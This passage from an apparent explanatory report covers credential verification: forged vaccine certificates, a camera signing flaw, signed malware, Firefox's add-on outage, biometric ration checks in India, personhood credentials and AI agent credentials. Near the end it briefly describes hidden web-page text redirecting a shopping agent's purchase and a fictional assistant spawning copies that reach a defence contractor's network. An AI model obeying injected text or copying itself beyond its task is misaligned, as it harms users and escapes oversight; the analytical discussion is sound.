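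The apps accepted the certificates for Hitler, Mickey Mouse and SpongeBob only briefly. Blocking individual codes was much less disruptive than replacing a signing key, because withdrawing a key would also invalidate every genuine certificate signed with it. But officials could block only the codes they knew about. The absurd names made these forgeries easy to spot, whereas a customer who paid €300 presumably wanted a certificate in their own name, which would look normal. Nobody outside the national health systems could count the forgeries, because there was no public log, which would have exposed people's medical records.

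### A camera that signed an AI-generated picture

Nikon's Z6 III camera could sign its pictures under C2PA, the standard for attaching a record of origin. In early September 2025 the photographer Adam Horshack found that he could make it sign pictures it had not taken. He used its multiple exposure mode, which combines several shots into one image. The camera signed the combined image even if part of it came from another camera that could not sign.

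PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how Horshack then used AI to generate a picture of a pug flying a plane. He converted it into Nikon's file format with the help of a second Z6 III, and used the multiple-exposure mode to have the first camera sign it. The signed image was an exact digital copy of the AI-generated one. The camera's software had failed to check that the picture came from the camera's own sensor before signing it, so Horshack did not have to steal or guess a key.

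Nikon suspended the signing service, which stopped more owners from installing certificates, but cameras that already had one could still sign pictures. It then announced that it would revoke every C2PA certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. Photographers who had never exploited the vulnerability lost their certificates too. As on the web, revocation did not reach every program. Heise's *Lessons learnt from the C2PA debacle* reports that some websites for checking pictures continued to accept the fakes.

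### Malware with valid signatures

Windows uses code-signing certificates to show who published a program. Signed programs raise fewer warnings, and antivirus software often skips them, so attackers want valid signatures. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, carried signatures made with keys from two Taiwanese hardware companies.

Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, in *Certified Malware* (2017), measured how common this was beyond such famous cases. Of 325 signed malware samples, 189 had valid signatures. In many cases the attackers had apparently obtained a software company's private key, which the company had failed to protect. Others had obtained a certificate by impersonating a real company, which the CA's identity check should have caught. The remaining 136 samples had signatures that did not match the file, often because somebody had copied them from a legitimate program.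 A correct check would reject these, yet more than 30 antivirus products failed to detect at least some malware disguised this way.

CAs never revoked about two-thirds of the compromised certificates that the researchers had found, according to *The Broken Shield* (2018), a follow-up by Kim, Kwon and colleagues. Even a revocation could fail because of how Windows treats dates. To keep old programs working after a certificate expires, Windows still accepts a signature if a trusted time stamp shows that the publisher made it while the certificate was valid. When a CA revokes a certificate, it therefore has to choose a date from which signatures no longer count.

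Suppose a thief steals a company's signing key in March and signs malware with it that month. If the CA sets the revocation date to 1 May, the March signature remains valid. Kim and colleagues found malware whose signatures stayed valid because a CA had chosen the wrong date, and revocations that never reached users' computers. An earlier date would stop more malware, but it would also block legitimate programs the company signed after that date. Shorter certificate lifetimes help on the web but do little here, because a time-stamped signature remains valid after the certificate expires.

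### The expired certificate that disabled Firefox add-ons

Mozilla checks add-ons, the small programs that extend its Firefox browser, more strictly than Windows checks old software. Firefox has refused unsigned add-ons since 2015, when malicious ones had become a serious problem. By 2019, this default-deny rule applied to more than 15,000 add-ons.

Nearly all the signatures on Firefox add-ons relied on a single intermediate certificate, which expired just after 1 a.m. UTC on 4 May 2019. Firefox checked each user's add-ons about once a day and turned them off at the first check after the certificate expired. Millions of people lost password managers and ad blockers, although there had been no attack and the add-ons were as safe as before. Users of Tor Browser, a privacy tool based on Firefox, lost the add-on that blocks dangerous scripts, so the security check made some of them less safe.

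Mozilla knew that the certificate was about to expire, and had already generated a replacement that it planned to deploy (Saint-Andre and Miller, 2019, *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report*). But staff believed that Firefox did not check the expiry dates of such intermediate certificates. They had confused this check with a similar one for the add-ons' own certificates, which Mozilla had turned off after an earlier incident. Mozilla's *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result* (2019) adds that the testers had no test for certificate expiry. Setting a test computer's clock forward would have revealed the problem.

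Signing every add-on again would have taken too long, so Mozilla made a new intermediate certificate with the same name and public key as the old one. Firefox could then trace the old signatures to the root through a valid chain. Mozilla kept its root key offline, so an engineer had to drive to where it was stored. Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019) reports that the fix went out less than nine hours after staff learned of the failure, and that most users had it six to twelve hours later.

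Mozilla sent the fix through a system it normally used for research studies. Android users and people who had opted out of studies or data collection had to wait for a full update. Some users lost data stored by their add-ons. A default-deny rule needs a repair channel that works during such a failure and does not require people to give up their privacy.

### Biometric checks for food rations in Jharkhand

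India applies a similar rule to food, where a wrong refusal matters more than losing an ad blocker for a day. The Public Distribution System supplies grain to around 800 million people through local shops, whose owners are called dealers. The grain has been free since January 2023 and was heavily subsidised before that. Households prove their entitlement with a ration card. Over the past decade, most states have also required a household member to confirm their identity, usually by fingerprint, against Aadhaar, the national identity database.

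The government had good reason to want better checks, because much of the grain it sent to the shops never reached the households. Some went to "ghosts", people who existed only on paper, which *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India's Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2022) calls identity fraud. Dealers also gave real customers less than their entitlement and sold the rest, which the paper calls quantity fraud. A fingerprint check can expose a ghost, but a dealer can still scan a real customer's finger and hand over too little rice.

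The same three economists had tested the checks with the government of Jharkhand, one of India's poorest states. They published the results in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2025). The government introduced the checks in random order across 132 sub-districts with about 15 million beneficiaries. Dealers in 87 sub-districts had to use fingerprint machines from 2016, while the other 45 kept using the old paper records for the time being. Because the order was random, later differences between the two groups should be due to the checks.

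The researchers drew a random sample of several thousand households from the government's list and interviewed them repeatedly in 2017 and 2018 about what they had received. The difference between their answers and official records of the grain sent to the shops was "leakage", the grain that disappeared on the way. This method measures fraud much better than official records alone, which cannot show what a customer took home.

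In this first stage the checks did not measurably reduce leakage, probably because most of the fraud in Jharkhand involved the quantity of food handed out rather than the identity of the recipient. The checks slightly increased the time and money that the average household spent collecting its rations. Nearly a quarter of households had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card before the trial, and the value of the food these households received fell by about 10%.

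In the second stage, which began in July 2017, the state used the machines' records to work out how much grain each dealer should still have, and sent that much less. Leakage fell substantially. But many dealers no longer had the grain shown in the records, presumably because they had sold it, and they passed part of the shortage on to customers. The researchers estimate that between a fifth and a third of the reduction in grain came out of the rations of real households. The state suspended the policy within months, after complaints.

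This second finding is less certain than the first because the new policy applied to every area at about the same time. The researchers had to compare the months before and after it, and something else could have changed in between. They estimate that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point during the reforms. They blame most of the harm on how the government managed the change, especially its decision to hold dealers responsible for grain that had gone missing earlier. Resetting the dealers' records might have caught much of the same fraud with less harm.

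### What the Indian government counts

The central government defends the system mainly by citing the number of ration cards removed. The Ministry of Consumer Affairs, Food & Public Distribution's *Digitization of PDS* (2025) puts the number at about 58.7 million between 2013 and 2024. The total had risen to 68 million by 2025, according to a parliamentary committee report covered in PRS India's *Standing Committee Report Summary* (2026). Removing duplicates and dead people from a list this large saves a lot of grain, which can go to families still waiting for a card.

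However, cards can be removed for reasons other than fraud. News reports such as one by ETV Bharat call the deleted cards "fake", but the ministry's list of reasons includes deaths, permanent moves and households that no longer qualify. The economists also traced a sample of the cards that Jharkhand cancelled between 2016 and 2018, and found that nearly nine in ten belonged to real households, though some of these may have been too well off to qualify.

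Officials also report that 98.75% of the grain is distributed with digital authentication. This figure leaves out people whom the machine turned away, because they received no grain. A shop could therefore refuse many customers and still score nearly 100%.

According to Kashmir Life's *Jammu Kashmir Sees 1.5 Lakh Ration Cards Deleted Over Five Years*, the ministry says people can instead use an iris scan or a code sent to their phone, or send another member of the household. The ministry has also advised states not to refuse food to genuine beneficiaries because of a technical failure. These rules are sensible but don't always work in practice. Muralidharan and colleagues found that few ration-card holders had a phone number correctly linked to Aadhaar. The parliamentary committee reported in July 2026 that fingerprint checks still failed for elderly people and manual labourers, whose fingerprints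 are often worn. LibTech India's *Report on 2 day consultation on Aadhaar* (2026), by a group critical of the system, describes continuing exclusions in several states, including Jharkhand.

Simpler alternatives have worked better. For wage payments in Andhra Pradesh, officials could take a fingerprint on paper or have a trusted local official vouch for the person, which seems to have greatly reduced exclusion. India's Supreme Court allowed the government to require Aadhaar for welfare benefits in 2018, but recognised the risk of exclusion and the need for such fallbacks.

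Jharkhand has since begun to remove unused cards. Vikram (2026), writing in the Hindi newspaper Prabhat Khabar, reports that the state suspended more than 400,000 in September. Another Hindi newspaper, Jagran (2026), reports that under a rule that applied from 1 October, cards unused for six months become inactive, and that households have until 1 January 2027 to restore them through an electronic identity check. Many of these households have probably moved away or no longer need the grain. But a family that gave up after repeated fingerprint failures would look the same in the records, and would have to pass another identity check to get its card back.

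### Why reducing one error usually increases the other

Even a tiny rate of wrong refusal affects many people when a rule covers everybody. As an illustration, suppose that a billion legitimate users have to show a credential and the check wrongly refuses 0.5% of them. That shuts out

0.005 × 1,000,000,000 = 5,000,000

people, nearly four times the population of Estonia. If each refusal were a matter of chance, those people could simply try again. But a labourer with worn fingerprints will probably fail the next time too, so the same people may be shut out again and again.

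A designer can usually reduce wrong refusals by making the check more lenient, but then it lets in more impostors. A fingerprint scanner, for example, computes a score for how closely two prints match, and somebody has to decide how high the score must be to count as a match. Suppose legitimate users score 80 on average and impostors 30, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The table shows what would happen if a billion legitimate users and ten million impostors each tried once. All the figures are invented.

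| Score required | Legitimate users refused | Impostors accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.35 million (0.13%) | 228,000 (2.3%) |
| 55 | 6.2 million (0.6%) | 62,000 (0.6%) |
| 60 | 22.8 million (2.3%) | 13,500 (0.13%) |

Raising the required score from 50 to 60 would keep out about 214,000 more impostors but also shut out over 21 million more legitimate users. At the strictest setting, about 70% of the people refused would be legitimate, because legitimate users greatly outnumber impostors. The number of refused applicants is therefore a poor measure of how much fraud a check has stopped.

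Checks without a score also trade wrong acceptances against wrong refusals. Hard-fail stops more stolen certificates than soft-fail but also blocks more legitimate sites. Nikon could have revoked only the certificates of cameras known to have signed fakes. That would have spared honest photographers but left other cheats undiscovered.

Reducing one kind of error does not always increase the other. A scanner that separates the two groups' scores more clearly can reduce both. Estonia's software update removed a risk without permanently shutting out anyone who installed it. Mozilla could have avoided its failure by installing the new certificate in time, which would not have let in any malicious add-ons.

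Combining two checks reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose each check wrongly refuses 2% of legitimate users and wrongly accepts 1% of impostors, and their errors are independent. If people must pass both, wrong acceptances fall to 0.01%, but wrong refusals rise to nearly 4%. If passing either one is enough, wrong refusals fall to 0.04%, but wrong acceptances rise to nearly 2%.

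A fallback, such as a code sent by phone, lets in people whose fingerprints don't scan, but it also gives an impostor another way in. If the codes are easier to steal than fingerprints are to fake, attackers will target the codes, much as they look for the weakest certificate authority.

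## Credentials that prove someone is a real person

A personhood credential shows that its holder is a real person who has not already signed up, without revealing who the holder is. That is enough for a website that wants one account per person, but not for a ration shop in Jharkhand, which needs to know which household is collecting the rice.

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) sets out the idea in detail. Its 32 authors, including DiResta, came from OpenAI, Microsoft, universities and digital identity groups. They assumed that AI systems could neither pass as a person offline nor break modern cryptography. An issuer could therefore check each person offline, and that person could use cryptography to prove the result online. The assumption about cryptography looks less safe since the official warnings of late 2026 about cryptographic methods now in use.

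The proposal has two requirements. First, an issuer must give each person at most one credential, and must make credentials expire or periodically recheck holders so that a sold or stolen credential stops working. Second, credential use must be unlinkable, meaning that each service knows the holder by a different pseudonym and nobody can connect the pseudonyms, even if the services and the issuer pool their records.

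The limit applies to each issuer separately, so a person could open three accounts on a site that accepts three issuers. The authors accept this because three accounts do much less harm than thousands, and because a choice of issuers stops any one of them from becoming too powerful.

They also list many caveats. A holder can sign up and then hand the account to an AI program. Websites can still track people through other information, such as browser details. People without a credential might lose access to services or find that others dismiss what they write, and an issuer might create fraudulent credentials for its own use. The authors disagreed about whether to build on state documents, biometrics or personal vouching, and endorsed no particular system. They thanked an employee of Tools for Humanity, the company behind the iris-scanning project World, for his contributions, though. Sam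 Altman co-founded that company and also runs OpenAI, where Adler worked.

### Counting people without identifying them

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A simple one shows that the prover knows a private key. As in the eMudhra case, let the public key be *Q* = *d* × *G*, where *d* is the private key.

1. The prover picks a random number *r* and sends *R* = *r* × *G*.
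2. The checker replies with a random number *c*.
3. The prover sends *z* = *r* + *c* × *d*.
4. The checker tests whether *z* × *G* equals *R* + *c* × *Q*.

If *d* is 4, *r* is 6 and *c* is 2, then *z* is 14 and both sides come to 14 × *G*. The checker can't work out *d* from *z* without knowing *r*. A cheat who doesn't know *d* can prepare a correct answer for only one value of *c*, because correct answers for two values would reveal *d*. The range of possible values for *c* is so large that the cheat has almost no chance of guessing the right one.

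More complex proofs can cover statements such as "I know a number whose hash is somewhere on this list". Suppose Ana wants an account at the fictional site forum.example.

1. When she enrols, her phone generates a random secret *s* and computes its hash, *C* = *H*(*s*), called a commitment. The issuer checks that Ana is a real person who has not enrolled before, and adds *C* to a public list. It never receives *s*.
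2. The issuer arranges the list in a Merkle tree, as Certificate Transparency (CT) logs do, and publishes the root hash.
3. Ana's phone computes a pseudonym for the forum, *N* = *H*(*s*, "forum.example").
4. The phone sends *N* to the forum with a zero-knowledge proof that it knows a secret whose commitment is in the tree, and that it computed *N* from the same secret and the forum's name.
5. The forum checks the proof against the published root and looks for *N* in its records. If *N* is new, it opens an account. If not, Ana already has one, or the forum has banned her.

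Cryptographers call *N* a nullifier. The idea comes from digital cash, where a similar number stops people from spending a coin twice. Another site would receive *H*(*s*, "shop.example"), and nobody without *s* can tell that both pseudonyms are Ana's. Worldcoin's *zero knowledge proofs* describes such a system, which World used before it changed its design in 2026.

The privacy depends on *s* being random. If an issuer derived it from a passport number, anyone could try every possible number until one produced Ana's pseudonym, much as Helme found eMudhra's keys. Some schemes have to start from a guessable identifier because they build on existing accounts or documents. *Web2 Nullifiers using vOPRF*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, warns that a single server computing the pseudonyms could identify people by guessing in this way, and proposes splitting the computation among several servers.

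IPTF, an Ethereum privacy project, describes how this works. The phone turns the identifier and the site's name into a point *P* on an elliptic curve, multiplies it by a random number *r*, and sends *r* × *P* to the servers, which jointly multiply it by a secret *k*. Each server holds only a share of *k*. The phone then removes *r*, which leaves *k* × *P* as the basis of the pseudonym. The servers never see *P*, and nobody can test guesses at the identifier without their help. They must limit requests, or a snoop could test guesses by querying them repeatedly. The protection also fails if enough servers collude.

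### What exists in late 2026

World's device, the Orb, photographs a person's face and irises and checks that the person has not enrolled before. World had verified nearly 18 million people in 160 countries by April 2026, according to *World launches upgraded ID for apps, AI & business* (Salmon, 2026). That was about three times the sign-ups announced in July 2024, but only about 0.2% of the world's population. *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (Axios, 2026) reported that World had struggled to get everyday users to sign up.

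World released a phone app in more than 150 countries in October, but users still have to visit an Orb to prove they are human, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026). That month, Zoom's business customers could also start using World ID to check that people on a call are not deepfakes.

EU law requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by 24 December 2026. By mid-September, only three of the 27 had delivered one, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). In early December, a Latvian official said that practically no country would meet the deadline and that the European Commission was still developing the certification requirements, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). Official counts of finished wallets may differ because a wallet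 that people can already download may still lack certification.

The EU wallet is an optional app that holds documents such as an identity card or driving licence. It can prove a single fact, such as the holder's age, and the law also allows pseudonyms. But under the initial specifications, pseudonyms work like passkeys, the login keys that phones create for websites, and one person can make several for the same site. The wallet could therefore be a basis for a personhood credential, but it does not yet limit people to one account.

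| System | Trust anchor | Evidence that someone is a distinct person |
|---|---|---|
| World ID | World's issuing keys and the root of its public registry | Iris scan, compared with earlier ones |
| EU wallets | Keys of national issuers, published in official lists | State registers and identity documents |
| British Columbia's Person Credential | The provincial government's key | Provincial identity records |
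| BrightID | Keys of the servers that analyse its network | Connections to other users |
| Proof of Humanity | A public registry on a blockchain | A video and a member's endorsement, open to challenge |

The community systems are small. Proof of Humanity had about 17,000 members in 2022, according to a figure cited by Adler and colleagues. Some companies instead build on existing passports and identity cards. In September 2026, World released software that lets people prove their age, nationality or possession of a valid document without showing the document, according to The Block's *World open-sources ProveKit, a zero-knowledge identity proving toolkit* (2026). The source of trust is still the state that issued the document, whichever company provides the app.

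### An invented person has no one to complain

Google could find the false certificates for google.com.gh because it knew its own names and certificates. Similarly, if an issuer kept a private list of the document numbers it had accepted, Ana could ask whether someone had enrolled with her passport. But nobody would ask about an invented person, and publishing that person's commitment wouldn't alert anyone because it looks as random as any other.

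Suppose an issuer has 100 million holders and wrongly enrolled 0.1% of them. That makes

0.001 × 100,000,000 = 100,000

false people. If these are mostly individuals who each managed to enrol twice, the harm is small. If one seller controls them all, they could outnumber 50,000 genuine responses to a public consultation by two to one. The seller could also use the same 100,000 credentials on every website that accepts them, and unlinkability would stop the websites from finding out.

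Even so, the credentials would make large-scale fakery much harder. In 2017 bots sent nearly 18 million comments to a US regulator's consultation on internet rules. That is 180 times as many as these false people could send if the regulator accepted one comment per credential.

False people have no real owners to raise the alarm, so outsiders have to look for false enrolment in other ways. The simplest is to compare the number of credentials with the population. In a country of 120 million adults, 100,000 false people would raise apparent coverage from 83.25% to 83.33%, a change too small to detect with a census. The fraud would be obvious if all the false people claimed to live in one town of 60,000, but a careful fraudster would spread them out. The comparison works even less well for World, whose 18 million holders live in 160 countries. It is more useful to compare the number of credentials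 with the number of completed checks. An auditor with access to Humanity Protocol's records could have noticed its reported millions of unverified IDs this way.

Issuers could also be required to record every commitment in an append-only log, and websites would reject any commitment missing from it. This would prevent an issuer from secretly creating credentials beyond the published total. If each entry showed the date and the enrolment office, outsiders might notice 5,000 enrolments from one office overnight, much as Mozilla noticed the odd hours on WoSign's certificates. But if only two people in a village enrolled that day, those details would help identify them. Publishing weekly totals for each office would protect privacy better but make unusual activity harder to notice. As with CT, everyone must also see the same log.

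An outside auditor could examine a random sample. If 0.1% of entries are false, the chance that a sample of *n* contains at least one is

1 − 0.999^*n*

This is 63% for a sample of 1,000 and 95% for 3,000. The auditor still has to recognise the false entry, preferably by meeting the supposed holder, and an issuer that protects privacy may not have kept an address. Auditors could avoid this problem by sending volunteers to enrol twice or with forged papers, much as the Princeton researchers tested CAs by diverting traffic. These tests would measure how easily outsiders can cheat but would miss an employee who adds commitments directly to the list. To detect such additions, auditors could compare the list with records that staff cannot alter.

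Limits on issuers would contain the damage when the other measures fail. A website could cap the number of accounts it accepts from a city's issuer at the number of adults in the city, or slow down sign-ups if one issuer's holders suddenly arrived in large numbers. Hackers who controlled that issuer then couldn't get a million fake people accepted. Hardly any of the CA certificates that Durumeric and colleagues studied had a comparable limit. The website would need to know which issuer each holder used, which reveals little about the holder if the issuer has millions of holders but a lot if it has 300.

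### Withdrawing a credential without exposing its holder

If a personhood credential had a visible serial number, as a certificate does, websites could use it to link the holder's accounts. But if nobody can see which credential a person is using, a website can't easily check it against a list of revoked credentials.

A site can easily ban someone by blocking their pseudonym. Because pseudonyms on different sites can't be linked, the ban has no effect elsewhere. This protects a person whom one forum has banned unfairly, but it also lets the seller of 100,000 false people keep using them on other sites. To withdraw a credential everywhere, the issuer must first know which commitment to remove, and it may not know if it kept no link between people and commitments. It must then tell every website without giving them a common identifier, which it can do in three main ways.

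A status list gives each credential a numbered position in a row of bits, with 1 meaning revoked. For 100 million credentials, the list takes 12.5 megabytes before compression. The holder ordinarily reveals the position so that the website can look it up, and the position then identifies the credential like a serial number. The holder can keep the position hidden by proving in zero knowledge that its bit is 0, but this requires more computation and software that fewer websites and wallets support.

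A cryptographic accumulator condenses the set of valid credentials into one short value. In one design, each credential is a prime number. Suppose there are three holders, with the primes 3, 5 and 7. The issuer publishes

*A* = *g*^(3 × 5 × 7) = *g*^105

where *g* is a fixed number and everyone keeps only remainders after dividing by a huge number whose factors are secret. Holder 5 also stores a "witness", *g*^21. Raising it to the fifth power gives *g*^105, which matches *A*. The phone proves in zero knowledge that it has a prime and a matching witness, without revealing either. To revoke holder 7, the issuer publishes *g*^15 instead. Holder 5 now needs the new witness *g*^3, while holder 7 has no feasible way to compute a matching one.

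This hides the holder well, but every revocation changes everyone else's witness. If 1% of 100 million credentials were revoked each year, phones would have to keep up with about 2,700 changes a day. A phone that had been offline would have to catch up on the changes it missed before its owner could log in, or the website would have to accept an old value and risk accepting a revoked credential. A Merkle tree of commitments has the same problem, since removing an entry changes the root and many of the inclusion proofs.

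The third method is to issue short-lived credentials in batches. Ana's phone might collect 50 a week, each with a different key, and use each one once. To revoke her access, the issuer stops supplying new ones. The EU's technical framework for wallets includes batch issuance, and lets issuers skip revocation for credentials that last 24 hours or less.

Issuing credentials in batches leaves two problems. If the issuer signs the credentials in the ordinary way, it can record the signatures and later compare them with a website's records to identify Ana. Blind signatures, which an issuer makes without seeing what it signs, prevent this. Batches also conflict with the one-account rule, because Ana could use 50 unrelated credentials to open 50 accounts on the same site. To prevent that, every credential in the batch has to contain the same hidden secret, and Ana's phone has to prove that it computed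 her pseudonym from that secret.

| Method | What could link a holder's visits | When revocation takes effect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary status list | The credential's position in the list | When the website fetches a new list | Loss of unlinkability |
| Accumulator | Nothing in the proof itself | When the website fetches a new value | Constant updates to phones |
| Short-lived batch | The signatures, if website and issuer collude | When the current batch expires | Dependence on the issuer for new credentials |

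For most people, credentials that last about a week and contain a hidden common secret seem to be the best compromise. They don't require websites to fetch revocation data, which much of the software in the eMudhra case never did. But an outage of more than a week would lock out holders, and an issuer could quietly silence a dissident by refusing to renew her credentials. A second issuer would give her some protection.

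### Fraud at enrolment, sale and loss

Fraudsters can enrol with forged documents, bribe staff or misuse an employee's login, as people did to obtain vaccination certificates for Adolf Hitler. Checking the electronic signature on a passport's chip is safer than relying on a selfie or video call, but it shows only that a state issued the passport. A person with two nationalities may have two valid passports, so the credential issuer needs some other way to detect that both belong to the same person.

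People can also sell a genuine credential. Press reports in May 2023 described Chinese buyers paying around $30 for World accounts that people in poorer countries had opened. At that price, 10,000 accounts would cost $300,000, too much for a spammer but affordable for a government or a large fraud operation. Adler and colleagues expect the price to rise if issuance is limited, because sellers would be giving up their only credential. Renting is harder to deter because holders could keep their credentials while approving logins for somebody else. Adler and colleagues warn of "authentication farms" that would do this for bots.

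Checking the holder's face again makes a credential harder to sell. The strongest level of assurance in Worldcoin's documentation adds a check that the person using the ID is its legitimate holder. But a holder who is paid to help can still pass that check. Frequent checks also annoy honest users, and the authors warn that a dishonest website could pretend to renew a credential in order to collect photographs of identity documents.

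Loss is more common than fraud. If 2% of 100 million people lost their phones each year and the issuer gave them new secrets, two million people a year would get new pseudonyms. They would lose access to their old accounts unless they had another way in, and anyone a site had banned could return by claiming to have lost a phone. A backup copy of the old secret avoids both problems, but a thief can steal it or its owner can sell it.

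World's 2026 version replaces the single secret with an account that can have several keys. Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations* reports that users can now change keys, use several devices and recover an account. According to the developers' documentation, the registry is a Merkle tree (docs.rs, *world id primitives*) and a group of servers helps to compute the pseudonyms (docs.rs, *world_id_proof*). This design presumably lets the system recognise the same person after a change of keys. Coinlive reports that World also offers an optional recovery agent. Anyone who deceives or bribes that agent could take over an account without visiting an Orb, so recovery needs as much care as enrolment.

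### Who should issue personhood credentials

Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers because people can then avoid one they distrust or replace one that fails. The second benefit has a precedent on the web, where browsers could remove Symantec because its customers had other CAs to go to. But a site that accepts five issuers is only as safe as the weakest, and one person can open five accounts there without deceiving any issuer. A site can reduce both risks by choosing issuers whose eligibility rules don't overlap, such as two countries that each enrol only their own residents, and by limiting how many accounts it accepts from each. It would still have to decide whether to exclude people whose only issuer is a bad one.

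States have advantages over start-ups in issuing these credentials. They already keep birth and death records, have offices in most towns, and can give people who are wrongly refused a right of appeal. However, a state could also trace where its citizens use their credentials. A well-designed zero-knowledge system would prevent this, but not every state wants one. China introduced a national internet ID in July 2025 that gives websites less information about their users, but the authorities can still connect accounts to legal identities.

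Cryptography cannot stop a government from issuing credentials to people who don't exist. States already create false identities for undercover officers, and a state that runs influence campaigns could create many more. Foreign websites could limit the share of accounts that use that state's credentials, but few would be willing to reject everyone from that state. Government credentials would also exclude some real people. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that around 850 million people have no official identification, and a hostile government could withhold credentials from its critics.

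Biometric issuers can enrol refugees and others without papers and recognise someone who tries to enrol in two countries, which is World's strongest argument. But an issuer has to compare each newcomer with everybody already enrolled, so even a tiny error rate matters. If two different people's irises wrongly match once in 10 billion comparisons, an issuer with 100 million holders will turn away about 1% of genuine newcomers. Reducing that to 0.01% requires an error rate of one in a trillion. Some people also have no usable irises, and nobody can replace their eyes after a data breach.

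The hardware is another weak point. Nikon's camera signed a picture that its sensor had not taken, and a compromised Orb could similarly certify irises that do not exist. World has published the Orb's designs, which helps researchers look for mistakes, but Adler and colleagues point out that published designs do not fully prove what is inside a particular device.

World's funding gives it an incentive to grow. *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* (Dina, 2026) reports that World raised the money in July 2026 by selling its own cryptocurrency. Pantera Capital led the sale and is also among the first firms to work with World on its Zoom service, according to *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026). This is not evidence that World has enrolled fake people, but an issuer whose investors want more users has less reason to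 look for duplicates, just as a CA has little reason to turn away a paying customer. Independent tests of enrolment would help if the issuer does not choose the testers.

Systems based on personal connections don't require a government or a biometric scanner. Members vouch for people they know, and software looks for clusters of accounts with few links to everyone else. This can work well in communities where people already know each other. On a larger scale, a person with separate circles of friends may get a credential from each, while newcomers and isolated people struggle to get one. In-person gatherings, sometimes called pseudonym parties, are better at preventing duplicates. If every gathering happens at the same hour and each person leaves with one credential, nobody can collect two. The organisers still have to be honest, and people who are ill, at work or in prison can't attend.

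### The case for leaving the gates unbuilt

Some critics would rather have none of these issuers. They can point out that a credential does not make its holder honest, and that much online harm comes from real people using their own accounts. Once websites can easily demand proof of personhood, they may demand it where it isn't needed. People without a credential would lose access or credibility, and others would speak less freely because they did not trust the cryptography. Optional systems can also become compulsory in practice. According to Torpey, World offers to place Orbs in its customers' offices. An employee whose manager wants a scan before the next video call may not feel free to refuse.

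Adler and colleagues reply that without personhood credentials, websites overwhelmed by bots could start asking everyone for a passport, which would reveal much more. This is a good argument for using the credentials on sites that would otherwise demand identification, but it does not justify adding a check to a site that manages without one.

Many sites have other options. A forum can limit what new accounts may do until they have built up a record, and a government consulting the public can invite a random sample of residents by post instead of counting online comments. But newcomers to the forum have to wait, bots can also build up a record over time, and most residents won't receive an invitation. A site that must give every person exactly one vote or one free trial, and accept strangers immediately, has a stronger case for requiring the credential. It would still need a way to admit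 people whom every issuer had refused.

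## Credentials that identify AI agents

People sometimes give AI agents access to their accounts for honest reasons, such as comparing prices, booking travel or filling in forms. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reports that automated programs send more than half the traffic reaching the sites Cloudflare serves, and that AI agents are the fastest-growing part of it. A shop that refused every program would lose customers, so it needs a way to decide which ones to admit. An agent credential can help by tying an agent's key to an operator, a piece of software or a grant of authority.

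Suppose Maya asks a shopping agent to buy running shoes for no more than €120. An invented company, Basket, runs the agent on its own computers. The agent finds a pair for €95 at shop.example and starts a second program, a sub-agent, to pay for them. The shop has never dealt with Maya or Basket.

### What an agent credential can certify

The shop could learn four different things from a credential.

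| What the credential certifies | What the shop learns | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A key | The same key signed this request and an earlier one | Who holds the key |
| The operator | Basket answers for the agent | What Maya has allowed it to do |
| The software or model | Basket runs a particular version | Whether it will follow Maya's instructions |
| Delegated authority | Maya allowed a purchase of up to €120 | Whether she would have chosen these shoes |

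A key alone does little to identify an AI agent. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a popular way to connect AI models to outside tools, has let any program register itself and receive credentials. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, warns that this creates many anonymous clients with no link to a responsible developer.

Certifying the software is hard because an agent is more than its model. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the trained model from its configuration (the instructions and tools an operator gives it) and from the particular process running on a machine. Two agents with the same model can behave quite differently if their instructions differ.

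### Why a key does not identify one agent

A person has only one pair of irises, so an issuer can use them to limit each person to one credential. But an operator can copy an agent's program, memory and key in seconds, and the original and the copy will both produce valid signatures. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that nobody can enforce uniqueness without tying the key to hardware. Hardware protects only the key, so a copy running elsewhere might still get the original machine to sign for it, much as DigiNotar's intruders used the company's own software to sign certificates. An operator can also request more keys.

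*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a fictional home assistant that starts 17 copies of itself to improve a slow internet connection. The copies consult other companies' models, and one of these programs ends up using a defence contractor's network. Months later, some of the programs no longer exist, and nobody can establish which one was responsible or how many agents took part.

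Copying also undermines spending limits. If two copies of Maya's agent each present her €120 permission to a different shop, both shops' checks can succeed and she could pay €240. To prevent this, a payment provider has to keep a single record of her spending. A forum that wants to limit posts has to count the people or operators behind the agents, because agents can be copied.

### Why none of this certifies good behaviour

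The same model can respond differently to the same input, and a web page can contain hidden text that changes what an agent does. If such text causes Maya's agent to buy something else, the payment will still carry a valid signature, as some malware has.

An agent can also change after an issuer certifies it. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, describes an agent certified to write and test code that later acquires a web browser through a plug-in marketplace. Existing systems would keep accepting its certificate. Zhou proposes including a hash of all the agent's tools in the certificate and checking it against the tools in use at each request. Adding a tool changes the hash, so the agent needs a new certificate. But for closed-source tools, the hash covers only a public description, so the supplier could change the code unnoticed.

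Zhou also suggests detecting a swapped model by running recorded requests again and comparing the results. If *n* randomly chosen requests all pass, one can be confident at level 1 − *α* that the agent departs from its declared model in at most a share

1 − *α*^(1/*n*)

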